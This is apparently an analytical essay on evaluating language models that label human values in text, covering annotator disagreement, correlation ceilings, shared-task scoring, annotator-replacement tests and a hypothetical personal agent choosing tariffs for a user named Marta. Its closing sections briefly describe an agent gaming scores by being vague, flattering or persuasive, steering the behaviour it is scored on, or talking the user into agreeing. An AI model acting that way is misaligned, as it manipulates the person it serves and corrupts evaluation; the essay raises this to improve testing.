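Suppose five readers label 100 texts for security and split three to two on every text. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 100% when compared with the majority label for each text, but only 60% when compared with every reader's label, because it contradicts two of the five readers each time.

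If five readers split three to two on every text, a model that gives one answer per text can match at most 60% of their individual labels. The five readers form ten pairs, and only four of those pairs agree on any given text, so two readers agree on 40% of texts on average. A model that always sides with the majority therefore agrees with the readers more often than they agree with one another.

A model that copies one reader perfectly scores 100% against her labels. If all five readers are in the minority equally often, it scores only 60% against the majority's labels. It would come last in a contest scored on aggregated labels, even though she would want it as her assistant.

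*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine. Eight physicians judged whether choices in 50 clinical cases promoted a value, violated it or did neither. They agreed with one another on 59.0% of the judgments and with the benchmark's existing labels on 70%.

### Labels made by language models

Language models can also supply the reference labels. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten original values, using labels chosen by two language models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini. Twelve people then read the texts, two per text, and picked the most prominent value without seeing the models' labels.

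The table shows three ways to count how often people supported the models' labels. The last column gives the expected result if each person had a 78.1% chance of agreeing with the label, regardless of the text or the other person's choice.

| Support for the models' label | Reported | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| From at least one of the two people | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| From a single judgment | 78.1% | 78.1% |
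| From both people | 61.1% | 61.0% |

The three figures are in effect one result counted three ways. The 95% also depends on how many people the researchers asked about each text. If they had asked five, each with the same 78.1% chance of supporting the label, at least one would have supported it more than 99.9% of the time.

The close match in the last column is a little surprising. If some texts were clear and others ambiguous, both people would have supported the label more than 61% of the time, and both would have rejected it more than 5% of the time. So the disagreement seems to be spread fairly evenly over the texts, which fits mistakes and differences between readers better than a minority of ambiguous texts.

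The two people agreed with each other on 624 of the 1,000 texts (62.4%). They both chose the models' label on 611 of those and a different value on the other 13. This is good evidence for the labels on these texts, but the texts were unusually clear. The two models had both labelled 43,165 texts and agreed on about a third of them, and the researchers took the highest-scoring texts for each value from that third. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with only 20% of ValueLlama's self-direction labels. A personal agent would also have to handle unclear messages, like the two thirds of texts on which the models disagreed.

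Chetvergov and colleagues then tested 21 models against these labels. The best, Gemma-4-26B, matched 85.9% of them, more than the human readers did. This doesn't show that Gemma recognises values better than people, because it may share errors with the two models that made the labels. If language models tend to read a demand for equal treatment as kindness to particular people, the labels could contain that error. The scoring would then count Gemma as right for repeating it and a person who saw universalism as wrong.

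The human labels offer some protection against shared errors. When the researchers kept only the 611 texts on which both people supported the label, the models' ranking hardly changed. But nobody checked the discarded texts, where these errors may be more common. The main test also included the 50 labels that neither person supported.

Agreement among models is weak evidence that their predictions are good. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of moral language in several genres, found that prompts asking for an explanation increased agreement among models without improving their predictions overall. The worst-performing models also gave the most consistent answers across prompts.

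### The highest score a model can reach

A correlation of 0.3 with readers' ratings sounds low, but it could be close to the best possible if the ratings are noisy. To find the limit, treat each rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = shared part + personal part + noise

The shared part of a rating is what readers in general see in the text. The personal part is how one reader consistently departs from that, and noise is whatever would change if she rated the text again. We assume these parts are unrelated and scale ratings to have variance 1. We write *s* for the variance of the shared part and *p* for the variance of the personal part.

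1. Two readers have only the shared part in common, so their ratings correlate at *r* = *s*.
2. A perfect predictor of the shared part has variance *s*, and its covariance with any reader's rating is also *s*.
3. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √*s* for the predictor and 1 for the rating. That gives *s*/√*s* = √*s* = √*r*.

If two readers correlate at 0.20, the highest correlation a model can reach with one reader is √0.20, or about 0.45. This limit is higher than 0.20 because quirks and noise from both readers lower the correlation between them, while only one reader's lower the correlation with a perfect predictor. A model that correlated with readers at 0.30 would correlate with them more strongly than they do with each other, but would capture only 45% of the variance in what the readers share (0.30² / 0.20).

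*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the limit for datasets in which people disagree more about some items than others. The method takes the variance of the items' average ratings and subtracts the part that disagreement among raters would produce. If the estimate is correct, its square should equal the correlation between two separate rounds of rating. Cumlin found no public dataset that people had rated twice, so he split each dataset's raters into two halves. On one set of speech recordings, the method predicted a correlation of 0.798 between the halves, and the actual correlation was 0.801. The largest error was on another set of recordings, where the method predicted 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297. None of the four datasets concerned values.

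Researchers can also raise the limit by averaging more ratings, which makes the standard less noisy but doesn't improve the model. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which used ratings of how safe streets look in photographs, puts the limit at 0.366 for one rating per image and 0.780 for the average of ten. A score against averaged ratings therefore can't be compared directly with a score against individual ratings.

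The limit on a system's score is also different from human performance. In a test of spoken fluency, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) found that one trained rater's scores correlated with the average of 80 raters at about 0.6, while a perfect model could reach 0.99. A program with a correlation of 0.7 would beat the typical rater but still be far below the limit.

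### The limit for a personal model

A model of one particular reader can also predict the personal part of her ratings. If her ratings correlate at *t* when she repeats them, then *t* = *s* + *p*, and by the same reasoning the limit on the model's correlation with her ratings is √*t*. The table shows how much this raises the limit when two readers correlate at 0.20.

| Correlation of a reader's ratings with her own repeat ratings | Limit for a shared model | Limit for a personal model |
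|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

In the first row, readers agree with themselves no better than with others, so there is nothing personal to learn. In the last row, a personalised model could do twice as well as a shared one. A personalised model's score is hard to judge without knowing which row applies. Researchers seldom measure how consistently readers agree with themselves, although *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) suggests that for subjective tasks this may be a better sign of quality than agreement between people.

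*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) measured how consistently two annotators repeated their own ratings of how subjective a text is. Their repeat ratings correlated with their first ratings at 0.579 and 0.419, which would put their personal limits at 0.76 and 0.65. Different annotators' first ratings correlated at no more than 0.24, which would suggest a large personal part if the two annotators had understood the task the same way in both rounds. They probably hadn't, because in the second round they correlated with each other at 0.678, more than either did with her own earlier ratings, and the three-part model doesn't allow that.

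Inconsistency in a model's answers also lowers the limit. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates the limit by multiplying the reliability of the human ratings by that of the model's predictions and taking the square root of the product. If a model's answers correlate at 0.8 from one run to the next, the limit falls from 0.45 to 0.40.

For the posts from X, two readers correlated at 0.201 and the personalised model reached 0.334. The formula only approximates these figures, because Epstein and colleagues averaged rank correlations calculated within posts, where most ratings were tied at 0. The three-part model predicts that one reader will correlate with the average of five others at about 0.33, but the study found 0.26 when it compared each reader with the post's other readers.

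Part of that gap could arise because readers agree more on some posts than on others, which would lower the limit. Suppose readers correlate at 0.40 on half the posts and at 0 on the rest. The average correlation is still 0.20, but the limits for the two halves are 0.63 and 0, which average 0.32. The models in that study may therefore be closer to the limit than the 0.45 figure suggests.

### Scores for a divided readership

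A correlation with the average reader doesn't show whether a model can predict when readers will disagree. The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, in which teams compete on the same datasets, test this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which used four datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another. Teams could predict the share of readers who chose each label (a soft label), each reader's own label, or both.

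Earlier editions scored soft labels by cross-entropy, which the organisers dropped because it can behave counterintuitively. Even a perfect prediction has a loss above 0 if readers disagree. For labels without an order, the new edition used Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. A perfect prediction always scores 0. If readers split 60–40 and a model predicts 80–20, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

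For ratings on a scale, the organisers used Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each misplaced share of the ratings by how far it has to move. If every reader gives a post 1 for tradition, a prediction of 2 is off by 1 and a prediction of 6 is off by 5, whereas under Manhattan distance both have the maximum error. Researchers could adapt Wasserstein distance to Schwartz's theory by counting steps around the circle of values.

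Manhattan distance has a weakness when each text has few readers. Suppose each reader has a 10% chance of seeing purity in a text. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five readers will see it, so a prediction of 0% has the lowest expected distance. Cross-entropy would favour the accurate prediction of 10%. A team that trained its model to minimise Manhattan distance could therefore do well by ignoring small minorities, even though the contest is about disagreement.

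Some other measures have similar gaps. Ni and colleagues also used variance correlation, which tests whether a model predicts the most disagreement where people disagree most. A model that predicts 20% "yes" when 80% of readers say yes gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority answer wrong.

The 2025 results suggest that predicting how much people disagree is easier than predicting who disagrees. On the irony dataset, most teams predicted the soft labels better than a baseline that gave every text the most common distribution. Only the winning team clearly beat the equivalent baseline for individual annotators, getting 28.9% of labels wrong against the baseline's 31.6%. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the dataset's large number of annotators, 506, made the task hard.

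Teams did far better on two datasets that the same four people had labelled in full. On one of these, the best system got 12.4% of individual labels wrong, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. The leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations of their labels, which a personal agent will rarely have.

The choice of score has also affected which approaches look promising. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023) describes an entry to the 2023 edition that predicted each annotator's labels but didn't beat the team's simpler baseline on the official measures. The team objected that those measures captured only the overall level of disagreement. But in 2025, the three leading teams all predicted individual labels first and derived the soft labels from them, so modelling individuals can help even when the individual predictions aren't scored directly.

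Every annotator in the 2025 test had also appeared in the training data. The contest therefore gives no evidence about how well a system would do with a new user.

### Can a model stand in for a reader?

Researchers who want to replace paid annotators need a yes-or-no answer, which a distance or a correlation doesn't give them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose this procedure:

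1. Leave out one annotator, and compare that person's labels and the model's with those of the remaining annotators.
2. Count how often the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
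4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with separate categories, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible result. This makes the test unsuitable for a personal agent. Suppose the same two of the five readers, Dina and Emil, always dissent. When the test leaves Dina out, the model agrees with three of the other four readers, while she agrees only with Emil. The model easily outscores both Dina and Emil, although it contradicts them on every text.

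The result also depends on the allowance. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost all models passed when it was above 0.3 and almost all failed when it was below 0.05. Someone could also make a model pass by comparing it with careless annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree.

The test needs the same annotators to label all the texts, which is rare in large datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if there is good statistical evidence that the swap doesn't increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35.3% of the combinations tested with a standard prompt that asked for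 step-by-step reasoning.

In simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups of readers usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group made up most of the pool. Random answers could also pass when human agreement was below 0.1. A random label removes above-chance agreement from two of the three pairs in each panel, so alpha falls by about two thirds. If alpha starts at 0.05, it falls by 0.03, which is within the 0.095 the test allows. If it starts at 0.20, it falls by 0.13, which is more than the 0.08 allowed.

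Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. That excludes a lot of work on values, including the energy survey comments, where agreement among five students was barely better than chance. The test also can't detect errors that people and models share.

Researchers who want to preserve differences between readers can use a stricter variant, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much. This should catch a model that always gives the majority label. But a model that picked one of the human labels at random for each text would probably pass, because swapping one reader's label for another's leaves the average agreement unchanged. Such a model would reproduce the right amount of disagreement but would not represent any particular reader's view. Testing separately within each group of readers is a better safeguard, if researchers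 know which groups matter.

### What each standard can certify

The table compares six standards that researchers could use, and gives an easy way to score well on each without knowing the person.

| Standard | What a good score can certify | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The system predicts what most of these readers would say | Drop disputed texts, or recruit readers who think alike |
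| Label distribution | It predicts how divided readers will be | Predict the usual split for every text |
| Individual label | It predicts how a known reader labels texts | Learn how often each reader uses each label |
| Questionnaire | It predicts how people describe their own priorities | Give everyone the population's average answers |
| Later behaviour | It predicts what people do in similar situations | Predict that people will stick with the default |
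| The person's endorsement | The person accepts the description or decision | Be vague, flattering or persuasive |

A system can meet one standard and fail another even when both standards are sound. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked people how similar various texts were to their own thoughts, then checked whether people who scored high on a value in a questionnaire felt closer to the texts labelled with it. Only 5% of the texts sampled from one dataset and 10% from another kept their original labels on this test. The researchers conclude that the labels that failed probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes.

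That conclusion seems too strong. A text can plainly express concern for other people and appeal equally to nearly everyone. Agreement with such a text won't correlate with questionnaire scores. The researchers also had GPT-4o write replies meant to express a particular value, and only 11.25% passed. Their result better supports the claim that the values readers see in a text differ from the values held by people who agree with it.

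The questionnaire-based labels also contain errors. Han and colleagues tested each of the 520 replies in their final benchmark against ten values, using about 46 raters per reply. Of the 5,200 correlations, 549 were strong enough to keep. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce roughly 200 correlations that strong.

Later behaviour is harder to fake in some ways, since Marta either switches supplier or doesn't. But if most people never look at their contracts, a system that always predicts that they will stay with their supplier will usually be right. An agent can also influence the behaviour that researchers use to score it. If it shows Marta only one tariff, she will probably take that tariff, and the agent's prediction will look accurate.

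Endorsement is useful because it comes from the person the agent serves, who may know things that no record contains. It is most informative when she compares the estimate with a plausible alternative without knowing which is which. Otherwise she may be deferring to the machine, as the doctoral student may have been when he accepted a chatbot's account of his indifference to national security.

### When an agent fails

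A classifier fails when its label differs from the reference, but an agent can mislabel a message and still do the right thing, for example by picking a green tariff that Marta likes for its price. An agent can also agree with readers on nearly every label and still do serious harm through its few mistakes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that acts on labels. A language model rates posts for Schwartz's nineteen values, and a feed uses the ratings to decide which posts people see.

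An agent adds up evidence over many messages, so errors in one direction are worse for it than scattered ones. The models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. Suppose Marta writes 100 messages that express universalism and 100 that express benevolence. On the study's figures, these models would label about 50 of the 200 as universalism and 111 as benevolence. Her agent would conclude that she writes about people close to her more than twice as often as about the wider world, and more messages would make it more confident in that error. The two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so a score that gives only a small penalty for confusing neighbouring values would hide most of the problem.

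How bad a mistake would be also matters. Suppose asking Marta a question causes her 1 unit of annoyance, a wrong choice that she can cancel causes 2, and a wrong three-year contract causes 50. If the agent is 90% sure what she wants, acting without asking causes an expected 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units for the choice she can cancel and 0.1 × 50 = 5 units for the contract. Asking causes 1 unit, so the agent should make the cancellable choice without asking but ask about the contract. An agent that signed the contract without asking would have failed even if it guessed right, because it took a risk that one question could have avoided.

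This calculation works only if the agent is well calibrated, so a test should check its confidence as well as its answers. The test should also deduct points for questions, because otherwise an agent that asked Marta about every purchase would get a perfect score while saving her no effort.

Testing single decisions doesn't reveal some failures. If Marta says her message was about independence and the agent keeps choosing as if it were about the planet, the agent has failed, even if its first reading was reasonable. An agent that talks her into agreeing with its estimate has also failed, even though her endorsement, her next questionnaire and her later purchases might all match what it predicted. To detect that, researchers would need a record of what she wanted before the agent began advising her.
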